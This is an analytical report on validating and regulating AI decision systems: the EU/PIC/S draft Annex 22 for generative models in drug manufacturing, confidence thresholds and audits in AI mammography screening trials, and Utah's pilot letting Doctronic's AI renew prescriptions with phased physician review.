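| What PIC/S asks for | Difficulty with a vendor's language model |
|---|---|
| Test cases that played no part in training | The company can't inspect the text that the vendor trained the model on |
| A record of the features behind each output | The model's explanation is more generated text, and may not describe how it reached its answer |
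| A confidence threshold for answering "undecided" | A high probability for the next word doesn't mean that the statement is true |
| Control over changes to the model | The vendor may change the model without the company being able to tell |

Some of these difficulties come more from the arrangement with the vendor than from the technology. A company that runs its own fixed copy of a model controls which version it uses, and complaints that arrive after training ended can't have been in the training text. The problems with explanations and confidence remain even when the company controls everything else.

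### The case for a rule based on risk

Manufacturers want regulators to judge how a model is used instead of what type it is. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), from the international drug company federation IFPMA, calls the draft annex very prescriptive and restrictive. The federation points out that EU annexes are regulation, not just guidance, and that other countries could adopt this one through PIC/S. It would start from existing international guidance on quality risk management and add rules only for hazards that guidance doesn't cover. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering's *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence* similarly asks for the annex to make clear that quality risk management applies to AI.

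Under the draft, companies should apply its requirements according to risk, but the scope clause excludes generative models from critical uses before anyone assesses the particular use. For example, a factory might use a language model to flag urgent complaints about possible contamination, while staff still read every complaint within a day. A mistake by the model would delay the reading of an urgent complaint by at most a day. If sorting complaints counts as critical, the draft treats this model the same way as one that releases batches by itself.

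This is a strong argument against a rule based on the type of model. IFPMA is less convincing when it calls manufacturing a "safe space" for AI, partly on the grounds that factory data are rarely personal or ethically sensitive. Using such data reduces privacy risks but doesn't make a contaminated injection less dangerous. IFPMA also suggests that regulators may hold digital tools to a higher standard than people because the tools are less familiar to them. If so, the remedy would be to measure people's performance too, which IFPMA acknowledges is challenging.

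The paper warns of an inherent risk that human oversight of AI will erode, possibly more so with the human-like output of language models. It recommends training and qualifying reviewers and making their responsibility clear. Training may not be enough, since physicians with 20 hours of it still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. A risk-based rule that allows generative models because a person checks them would therefore need evidence of how well that person catches errors.

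Drapeau thinks the dispute over the exclusion matters less than it seems, since either outcome leaves a qualified person at the decision point. He would base the reviewer's qualification on a test used in sterile drug factories, where operators fill containers with a nutrient liquid instead of the drug to see whether anything grows. That test covers the operators and the equipment together, and either can cause it to fail. He would qualify a reviewer for one system, one version and one task, and check whether she can spot specific faults such as a fabricated reference. If the system, version or task changes, someone has to reassess the qualification.

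This is a sound way to define what a company has to show, but it could require a lot of work. If a vendor updates its model every month and 12 reviewers must each judge 50 known errors after every update, together they must make 7,200 judgements a year. Drapeau also concedes that reviewers must catch failures they may not be able to see, in text that sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

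### EMA reconsiders

The regulators have moved some way toward the industry's position. In a May 2026 interview, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group at EMA, said the drafting group had to decide whether the text could move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models and toward a model's impact on quality and patients and how companies could reduce the risk.

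The workshop followed with an open session on 30 June, and the drafting group held a closed review on 1 July. The workshop's main subject was guardrails, technical controls that block or flag certain outputs. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry and professional associations. Human oversight and accountability had 35 minutes before questions, less than half the time allotted to validation and life-cycle management. The agency had also invited academics and other regulators, so the list of speakers doesn't show whose views prevailed.

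EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report, but neither the report nor the final annex had appeared in public sources by early November 2026. In February, EMA (2026) had told industry representatives to expect the annex by the end of the year, but the June minutes gave early 2027 as the publication date. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November. The exclusion of generative models is therefore a published proposal that its drafters are reconsidering, and a company planning a system now can't safely assume that the exclusion will be kept or dropped.

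EMA asked the experts whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient. It also asked about high-risk uses in which a defect is hard to detect but could seriously affect a patient. An annex based on the answers could still bar generative models from some decisions, such as clearing a sterile injection for sale. But the restriction would then be based on the harm a mistake could do, and it might have to apply to deterministic models too.

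## Choosing which cases go to a person

Where the rules let a model decide alone, a company can still send some cases to a person. It can pick them by the model's confidence score, by the model's answer, or at random, or it can keep one human reader instead of two. Each choice leaves a different set of outputs that no one reviews before they take effect, and for those the company needs evidence of how the model performs on its own.

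| Workflow | Outputs that become final | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides when its confidence score is high and refers the rest | Every output above the threshold, whichever answer it gives | The error rate among the cases it decides |
| The model clears one answer alone and refers the other | Only the clearing answer, such as "normal" | How many abnormal cases it clears |
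| The model replaces one of two readers | None, since the other reader sees every case | What the reader and the model find between them |
| An independent measurement replaces case review | Outputs for cases that nobody measures | The error rate there, and which faults the measurement would catch |
| A person audits a sample afterwards | All of them | Full standalone performance, before release |

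Software that reports normal chest X-rays belongs in the second row, and the camera that inspects Drug B's vials in the fourth.

It is easy to collect the wrong evidence for the third row. Suppose a first reader finds 80 of 100 cancers and a second reader finds ten of the other 20. To match the second reader, a model that takes their place has to flag at least ten of those 20, and whoever settles disagreements has to accept those flags. High sensitivity on all 100 cancers doesn't establish this, because the model could be finding the same 80 as the first reader.

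### Letting the model decline to answer

*Selective prediction* means that a model answers some cases and declines the others. The company sets a threshold, and the model decides only the cases with a confidence score above it. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model decides, and the *selective error rate* is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Health Imaging describes an early version for mammograms from the Berlin company Vara. The system refers an image to a radiologist whenever its confidence is too low to rule out a suspicious finding.

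With made-up but plausible numbers for 10,000 cases, the trade might look like this.

| Threshold | Cases decided | Errors among them | Selective error rate | Cases referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 8,500 | 51 | 0.6% | 1,500 |
| 0.99 | 6,000 | 6 | 0.1% | 4,000 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 sends another 2,500 cases to people, but the model would have got only 45 of those wrong, or 1.8%. If reviewers get more than 1.8% of them wrong, the stricter threshold adds errors overall. Review is more likely to help with the 1,500 cases below 0.90, because the model is wrong on about 10% of them. Those cases are probably hard for people too, so a company should test its reviewers on referred cases rather than on a typical day's work.

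The company also has to fix the threshold before the final test, as it does the acceptance criteria.

### When 0.99 doesn't mean 99%

Confidence scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the model is right, so that about 99% of outputs with a score of 0.99 are correct. If a company checks 1,000 such outputs and finds 50 errors instead of ten, the model is overconfident, and a threshold meant to let through one error per 100 outputs lets through five.

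A company can avoid this problem by measuring the error rate above its threshold directly instead of inferring it from the scores, but the result applies only to similar cases. For example, suppose a model clears 6,000 of 10,000 women at a screening clinic where 1% have cancer, and two of the cleared women have it. Another clinic uses the same model and threshold for women with symptoms, 5% of whom have cancer. Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the model clears about 5,770 of every 10,000 women there, and ten of those cleared have cancer. A cleared woman's risk of having cancer rises from 1 in 3,000 at the first clinic to about 1 in 580 at the second.

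Rechecking the model is difficult because reviewers see only the low-scoring cases it refers to them. Their daily work shows the company how well the model performs on those cases, but not on the high-scoring ones, where its outputs are final. To check those, the company needs a random sample of high-scoring cases and a reference standard to compare the outputs against.

A high confidence score also offers little protection against unfamiliar inputs. A model trained without images of a certain implant may classify an image containing one as normal, with a score of 0.99. The workflow therefore needs a separate rule that sends any input outside the tested range to a person, whatever its score.

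### Clause 9 of draft Annex 22

Under the PIC/S draft, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction or classification during testing, where applicable. The model should also have an appropriate confidence threshold, so that it makes predictions "only when suitable", with "undecided" as an option for very low scores.

The log is the more useful half because, with a score beside every test result, a company or an inspector can work out coverage and error rate at any threshold, as in the table above, and judge whether the chosen one makes sense. But the clause doesn't mention calibration or define "very low". A model that answered "undecided" only below 0.60 might satisfy the wording even if a third of its answers at 0.70 were wrong.

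The clause also does not specify who handles the undecided cases. If a new camera lowers the scores and the referral rate rises from 15% to 30%, reviewers will receive twice as many cases. Someone will then suggest lowering the threshold, and the draft's change control should treat that adjustment as a change to a tested model.

### Ten thousand screening images

The arithmetic is easier to follow when the model can give only one final answer, here that a mammogram shows no cancer. Suppose 10,000 women each have a screening mammogram, 100 of them have cancer, and radiologists who read every mammogram find 90 of the cancers. If a model clears 6,000 mammograms, including two from women with cancer, the radiologists read the other 4,000. To find as many cancers as before, they must now detect 90 of the remaining 98, or 91.8%, up from 90%.

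How hard it is for the radiologists to find 90 of the remaining 98 cancers depends on which two the model cleared. If they would have missed both anyway, they will find 90 by working as before. If they would have found both, they would now find only 88 that way and would need to catch two of the ten they used to miss. They might manage it, since they have more time for each image and about one image in 41 now shows cancer, instead of one in 100. In Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's study, radiologists missed fewer cancers when cancer was common, although there half the images showed cancer.

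Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, did the same calculation with 114,229 real mammograms from one institution. They scored each image with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year. Cancer was present in 864 women, and radiologists had recalled 716 of them at the time. For any threshold, they could count the cancers that Mirai would have cleared and check which of those the radiologists had caught. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

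| Mirai clears scores up to | Images cleared | Cancers cleared | Of these, caught by radiologists | Former misses that readers must now find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21% | 17 | 11 | 11 of 142 (8%) |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | 30 of 129 (23%) |
| 0.10 | 56% | 123 | 75 | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 141 of 66 (impossible) |

Bernstein and colleagues assume for illustration that readers would find 30% of the cancers they used to miss. A threshold of 0.05 would then remove 36% of the reading without increasing the number of missed cancers. The reduction depends on this percentage, and they stress that nobody knows its true value. At 8%, the programme could clear only about a fifth of its images.

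The 0.20 threshold comes from Youden's J, a standard formula that picks the point where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. The formula gives one percentage point of missed cancers the same weight as one point of false alarms, which is a poor choice here. Even if readers found every cancer in the cases left to them, they couldn't make up for the cancers missed at this threshold.

Clearing images can also reduce false alarms, a benefit the table leaves out. At 0.05, the cleared women include 2,444 without cancer whom the radiologists had called back for more tests, about 27% of all false alarms.

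Mirai would have to clear about 14% of the cancers to remove 56% of the images. The worked example assumes a much better model, which removes 60% of the images and clears 2% of the cancers. Some commercial systems seem to come closer to that performance.

### What a 10% audit can show

The hospital in the worked example doesn't know that its model cleared two cancers. Suppose it re-reads a random 600 of the 6,000 cleared images and finds no cancers. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or 30 cancers in 6,000. With 30 cancers cleared, readers would have only 70 left to find, so the programme would find at least 20 fewer than its original 90.

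An audit can also come back clean even if the model is poor. If the model cleared two cancers, a 10% sample contains neither of them 81% of the time. If it cleared 20, ten times as many as expected, the sample still contains none about 12% of the time. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every cancer in the sample, but ordinary readers find 90%.

A bigger audit wouldn't make the idea work. To bring the upper bound down to two in 6,000, the hospital would have to check about 9,000 cleared images and find no cancer, and it doesn't have that many. Even if it did, the audit would nearly always find at least one cancer, because at the model's true rate 9,000 cleared images would contain three on average.

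Testing a model on known cancers is far more efficient. Showing that it clears at most 2% of them, allowing up to 12 misses, still takes about 970 cancers, or some 97,000 screening images at 1% prevalence. But these images can come from an archive with known outcomes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a standalone test on this scale in the UK, with 115,973 cases from five screening services.

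An audit is still worth doing to catch large failures. If an update made the model clear 60 of the 100 cancers, a 10% sample would contain six of them on average, and almost certainly at least one. The hospital might draw half the sample at random and half from images that scored just below the threshold, where ordinary misses should cluster. The random half is for faults like the implant, which can come with any score. The hospital should also watch the share of images that the model clears. A jump from 60% to 70% in a week takes no extra effort to notice and doesn't require anyone to find a cancer.

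One check covers all 6,000 women. When doctors diagnose an *interval cancer*, meaning one found after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, the hospital can look up whether the model cleared that woman's image. The results may take two years.

### MASAI and the second reader

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme, compared standard double reading with AI-supported reading in 105,934 women. Its main outcome was interval cancers. In the AI group, the software highlighted suspicious findings and scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

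So a radiologist read every examination. The model settled alone only whether a second radiologist would look.

The final results appeared in The Lancet on 31 January 2026. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that earlier analyses had found 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected with AI.

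AusDoc's headline figure of a 12% fall in interval cancers overstates what the trial showed. The results are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was at least acceptably close to double reading, and found that it was. There were too few interval cancers to show much more than that, roughly 82 with AI-supported reading and 93 with double reading.

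Other programmes have tried giving the second reading to the software outright. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared this arrangement with two human readers on 45,602 UK cases, including the arbitration that follows when readers disagree. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI as second reader and 48.0% with two people, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5% respectively. Both results met the margin the researchers had set in advance.

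*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found that using AI as an independent reader had effects ranging from a 20% fall to a 90% rise in the number of women recalled. The effect depended partly on how the programme settled disagreements. Designs that first sort examinations by risk reduced recalls by 11% on average.

The National Health Service is recruiting nearly 700,000 women for a much larger trial, EDITH, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, says that it covers 30 sites and tests software in place of the second reader. A radiologist still does the first reading, so even this trial won't show what happens when no radiologist reads a mammogram.

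### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

The best evidence on that comes from a trial in Córdoba, Spain. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women, screened between March 2022 and January 2024. In one, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 were classed as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

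| | Double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by a person | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Double reading missed 54 of them and the AI strategy missed 24. Of those 24, the software cleared 11 and referred the other 13 to radiologists, who missed them. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a statement by the system's manufacturer, compares 11 missed cancers with 54, which leaves out the 13 that the radiologists missed. The fair comparison is 24 with 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

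Clearing examinations lost 11 cancers and found none of the extra ones. The gain came from the third of examinations that people still read, where AI-supported readers found 54 new cancers and lost 13. This is the condition from the worked example, and the Córdoba readers met it by a wide margin. But there would be no reason to expect the same result from a programme that cleared examinations without giving its readers AI support.

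The trade-off was about 220 more recalls, roughly 190 of them for women without cancer. Sources disagree on whether the recall rate met the trial's standard for noninferiority. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that it did, while OncoDaily reports that it did not. OncoDaily must be right, because the margin was a 5% relative increase and recalls rose by 14.8%.

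Eleven is also a minimum, because the count would exclude any cancer that the software cleared and both radiologists overlooked. The trial couldn't compare interval cancers between the two strategies, because every woman had both.

Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, which produces a layered image of the breast instead of a flat one. From the reported workload figures, about one in every 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations that the software cleared had a known cancer, against one in 5,400 flat mammograms. The numbers are small, and part of the gap may arise because radiologists see more on tomosynthesis and so catch more of the cancers the software misses. The gap is still a good reason to validate the threshold separately for each type of image.

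A 2025 German study offers a larger but less direct estimate. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, software tagged 57% of 461,818 examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them. Radiologists working with the AI found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or about one in 7,700. Relying on the tag alone would have missed those 20 cancers and spared nearly 1,900 women a false alarm.

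The true loss could be higher. Radiologists in the comparison group, who worked without the AI, found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software rated normal, or about one in 4,300. The study reports a bias in reading behaviour between the groups, so their cases weren't quite alike. But automation bias could also explain the difference in detection rates, if readers looked less carefully at images tagged "normal". To find out what its model misses, a hospital should have the images read by radiologists who can't see the model's result.

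A retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations found that sending only the high-risk ones to radiologists could cut reading by about 70% but miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses this approach as a possible future design.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, concluding that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and for sorting cases, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. They want local validation before any deployment because accuracy varied so much between studies that a new programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their search ended in December 2025, before the Córdoba results and MASAI's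 final report. The Córdoba trial weakens their conclusion somewhat, but it tested only one product at one centre, and ScreenPoint Medical itself says that neither its FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers this use.

### What the saved time is worth

The Córdoba strategy saved 39,834 readings. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a 2026 Norwegian study, puts the time per reading at 30 to 60 seconds, so the strategy saved between 330 and 660 hours, or 30 to 60 hours for each of the 11 cancers that the software cleared.

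Having one radiologist read the low-risk examinations would have been a compromise. According to ScreenPoint Medical, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer in 91% of the relevant cases, which fits ten of the 11. A single radiologist might therefore have found about six of the 11, in half the reading time.

If each of the 220 extra recalls took an hour of a radiologist's time, they would use up between a third and two-thirds of the time saved. Similarly, according to the Norwegian study, replacing one of two readers halves screen-reading but has only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload.

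Radiologists might also find more cancers if they spent the time differently. The German software warned readers when they had passed an examination that it rated highly suspicious. They saw 2,233 warnings, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer, although a second reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Reading the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal" yielded 20 cancers. The warnings are less productive when two people have already read the examination. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a UK study, software flagged 1,345 examinations after ordinary double reading, and further review found 11 more cancers.

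A programme has to weigh the hours saved against the work of proving that no person needs to look at the images. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year, with two readings each, does 20,000 readings. A MASAI-style workflow would save 44% of them, or 8,800. Clearing 6,000 images automatically and double-reading the other 4,000 would save 12,000. The difference is 3,200 readings, or about 27 to 53 hours a year. Only this extra saving requires evidence from hundreds of cancers about images that no person will see.

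If that evidence took 3,000 hours of staff time to assemble, the hospital would need more than 50 years to recover those hours. A national programme that screens two million women a year would save at least 5,300 extra hours annually and recover them within seven months. Letting the AI clear cases alone therefore suits large programmes, or groups of hospitals that share one test, where the disease is rare and missed cancers eventually appear in a cancer registry. A smaller hospital with two readers per case gets most of the benefit by dropping one reader.

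The value of selective prediction depends on who receives the referred cases. It is worthwhile when the model can settle most cases and people are clearly better than the model at the rest. If reviewers also get the referred cases wrong, the hospital pays for both reviewers and standalone validation and gains little from either. Where an independent measurement exists, such as weight on a scale, it is usually the best value because neither fatigue nor the model's output affects it, but such measurements are more useful in factories than in hospitals.

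Re-reading 600 images takes five to ten hours, so any of these designs can include an audit. The standalone test should still come first, though teams may be tempted to run only the audit because it is quick.

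## Removing human review in stages: prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah's program for prescription renewals, physicians check every case at first and reduce their review as cases accumulate, whereas a hospital that adopts one of the workflows above decides at the start which cases a person will see. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a telehealth company, would use AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the program as the first in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

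### What the state waived

Utah's AI office, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily suspend state rules for one company to gather evidence. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the state's licensing division won't treat the AI's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice and will relax some telehealth rules.

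Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

An injured patient can still sue, but the division also agreed not to discipline a physician for relying on the AI if her only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents that physician as the accountable practitioner behind every order, although in the later phases she may never have seen the case.

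### How a renewal works

The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The AI compares the photo with records from Surescripts, a network that shows which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If it approves the renewal, the pharmacy receives an order for another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose.

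The signed list has 192 drugs, from antihistamines to the blood thinner apixaban, and leaves out controlled substances and injectables. The AI must refer a case to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, or the answers suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. A pharmacist still fills every order, but the agreement doesn't require her to repeat the clinical assessment.

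### 250 patients, or 250 prescriptions per group?

| Phase | Cases, as signed | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5% to 10%, afterwards |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement sets it at 250 patients in total. The state has since changed the threshold, though the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy doesn't say when. The office says each medication group now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

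If each of the nine classes on the drug list is a group, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advances. This is an improvement over checking 250 patients in total, who might have included hardly anyone on a blood thinner. But the 250 threshold only measures how much the system has been used, so even a bad system will reach it.

### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to the company's physicians, who considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

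For 1,000 requests, those percentages would give the following table.

| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information or agrees with the referral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI refers the case | 87 | 193 | 280 |

The 87 unnecessary referrals waste patients' time, but the 65 requests that the AI renewed and physicians would not have renewed on the spot could harm them. Physicians thought that 258 of the 1,000 requests needed something more than an immediate renewal, and the AI referred 193 of those, or 75%. That is more worrying than the 91% figure, although a physician asking for a lab result doesn't mean that the renewal was dangerous.

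When the first physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the AI's recommendations. If one physician's approval is enough, about 22 of the 65 doubtful renewals remain doubtful, and the AI's share of correct referrals rises to 90%.

The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate, which reached 97%. If a second physician had also read the 655 renewals that the first accepted, and had questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have accepted only 86% of the AI's recommendations.

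Getting the missing information would settle the 65 cases better. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives confirmatory lab results as an example of what the physicians wanted. Review was useful if those results changed the prescription for, say, ten patients, but if they changed nothing, the second physicians were right to approve the renewals.

The disagreements appear to have been mild. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that there had been no serious safety incidents and that Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". A State of Utah slide presentation adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

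Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, so the percentages are hard to use. If the sample were 100 recommendations, the 95% confidence interval around 91% would run from about 84% to 95%.

The state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare and the slides, but neither names the reviewer or reports any findings. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Its original term ended in October 2026. The state's FAQ page says the office must decide on any continuation, but doesn't say whether it has done so.

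### The earlier figure of 99.2%

Doctronic's application to the state cited a much higher figure. In a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 496 cases (99.2%). Doctronic's two founders are among the study's authors.

The AI's leading diagnosis matched in only 405 of the same cases (81%), so at least 91 patients had matching treatment plans despite different diagnoses. This can be harmless, since two kinds of sore throat may need the same rest and fluids, but it suggests that plans could match fairly easily.

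The drop from 99.2% to 91% doesn't mean that the AI got worse. An urgent-care doctor decides how to treat a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment still suits the patient. In the FDA's terms, these are different contexts of use, so the earlier study provides little evidence about renewals.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. But in May, the *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that the safety of AI prescription renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", partly because nobody knows how the patients who choose the service differ from others.

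### What 250 clean cases would show

If physicians find no serious error in the first 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. At that rate, about 12 of the next 1,000 patients would get a seriously wrong renewal, and in phase two the pharmacy would receive the order before a physician reviewed it.

If all 1,250 cases were free of serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would fall to 0.24%, or 24 in every 10,000 renewals. A 5% sample in phase three would contain about one of those 24. Whether 0.24% is acceptable depends on the drug and on the rate of serious errors in ordinary renewals, which the pilot's benchmarks don't measure.

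The bounds for individual drugs are far weaker. If 1,250 cases were spread evenly over 192 drugs, each drug would have six or seven, and seven cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of about 35%. The group rule lowers these bounds, but not by enough. The blood-thinner class has five drugs, including aspirin, so 250 prescriptions would average 50 per drug. With no errors, the upper bound for each drug would be about 6%. If only ten of the prescriptions were for ticagrelor, the bound for that drug would be about 26%.

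Doctronic could reply that most of the work is the same for every drug. Reading a label or checking a patient's identity is the same task for a statin as for a blood thinner, so it makes sense to pool cases across drugs when testing those steps. Pooling makes less sense when testing knowledge specific to one drug, such as which symptoms suggest internal bleeding.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that many patients come back for a second or third prescription. If the AI misses that a patient's kidneys are failing, it may get all three wrong, so 250 prescriptions from 100 patients provide less evidence than 250 from different patients.

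Most requests also don't test whether the AI makes the dangerous mistake of renewing a drug that the patient should stop taking. If 5% of patients should stop taking their drug, 250 requests include about 12 such patients. An AI that caught all 12 could still miss up to 22% of such patients in the long run.

Simulated patients would fill this gap faster than real ones. Testers could present the AI with 300 versions of a patient on apixaban who mentions black stools, a sign of bleeding, either plainly or in passing. If the AI referred all 300, its miss rate on similar cases would be at most about 1%. Outside testers have already found potential weaknesses in a red-teaming exercise, but checking how the system handles ordinary patients who forget or play down a symptom requires a different test.

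### Why agreement isn't safety

The reviewing physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention a recent hospital stay and the AI doesn't find out about it, neither does the physician. Both approve the renewal, and the case counts as agreement. A physician might also agree with the AI because of automation bias, or because both tend to renew whatever the patient already takes.

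Outcome data could reveal mistakes that the AI and the physician share. The state could follow patients for six months and count drug-related hospital admissions, abnormal lab results, and prescriptions that another doctor later stopped. It would need the same figures for similar patients who renewed in the usual way, because some people with chronic conditions will be hospitalized however they renew.

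Such a comparison needs more patients than were planned for the first two phases. If 1% of patients in the usual system have a drug-related admission within six months, a study would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 2%.

The January announcement included a promise to track safety outcomes, adherence and cost. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, "once safety is further established". On that timetable, the state would rely mainly on agreement rates to decide whether to stop advance review, and would get most of the outcome data after that review had ended.

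Until then it depends on reports from Doctronic, which must tell the state about any adverse outcome of which it "becomes aware". Doctronic may not learn of every such outcome. If a patient's potassium falls dangerously low two months after a renewal, for example, the patient may go to a hospital that doesn't know of the company and so wouldn't notify it.

### Access, missing records and slow harm

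Supporters' best argument is that many people have trouble getting a renewal at all. The May memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider, and says that the wait for a first appointment can be weeks or months. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure pills during that wait may be harmed even though no AI was involved.

Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that not taking medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. That would be 37,500 deaths, but faster renewals wouldn't prevent all of them, because his examples of friction include being unable to afford the medicine.

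Most of the gain in access doesn't require removing the physician. A patient in phase one can already apply at midnight, without an appointment. Phases two and three shorten the wait and reduce physicians' work. If a review takes three minutes, 10,000 renewals take 500 hours. If those renewals include 24 serious errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, reviewers spend about 35 hours for each error they prevent, which seems well worth it. If there are only two serious errors, they spend more than 400 hours for each one prevented, and the case for reducing review looks much stronger. The pilot needs to establish which error rate is closer to the truth.

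In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argues that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then works out whether the drug is responsible.

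The state refused. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer an objection to phases two and three. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, made that objection in May, warning of a path to episodic human review. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

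Both sides have a point about missing records. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but not whether her kidney function has since declined. The May memorandum replies that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. Covering doctors approve them from a queue with little review of each one. A Utah pharmacist may also give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorization.

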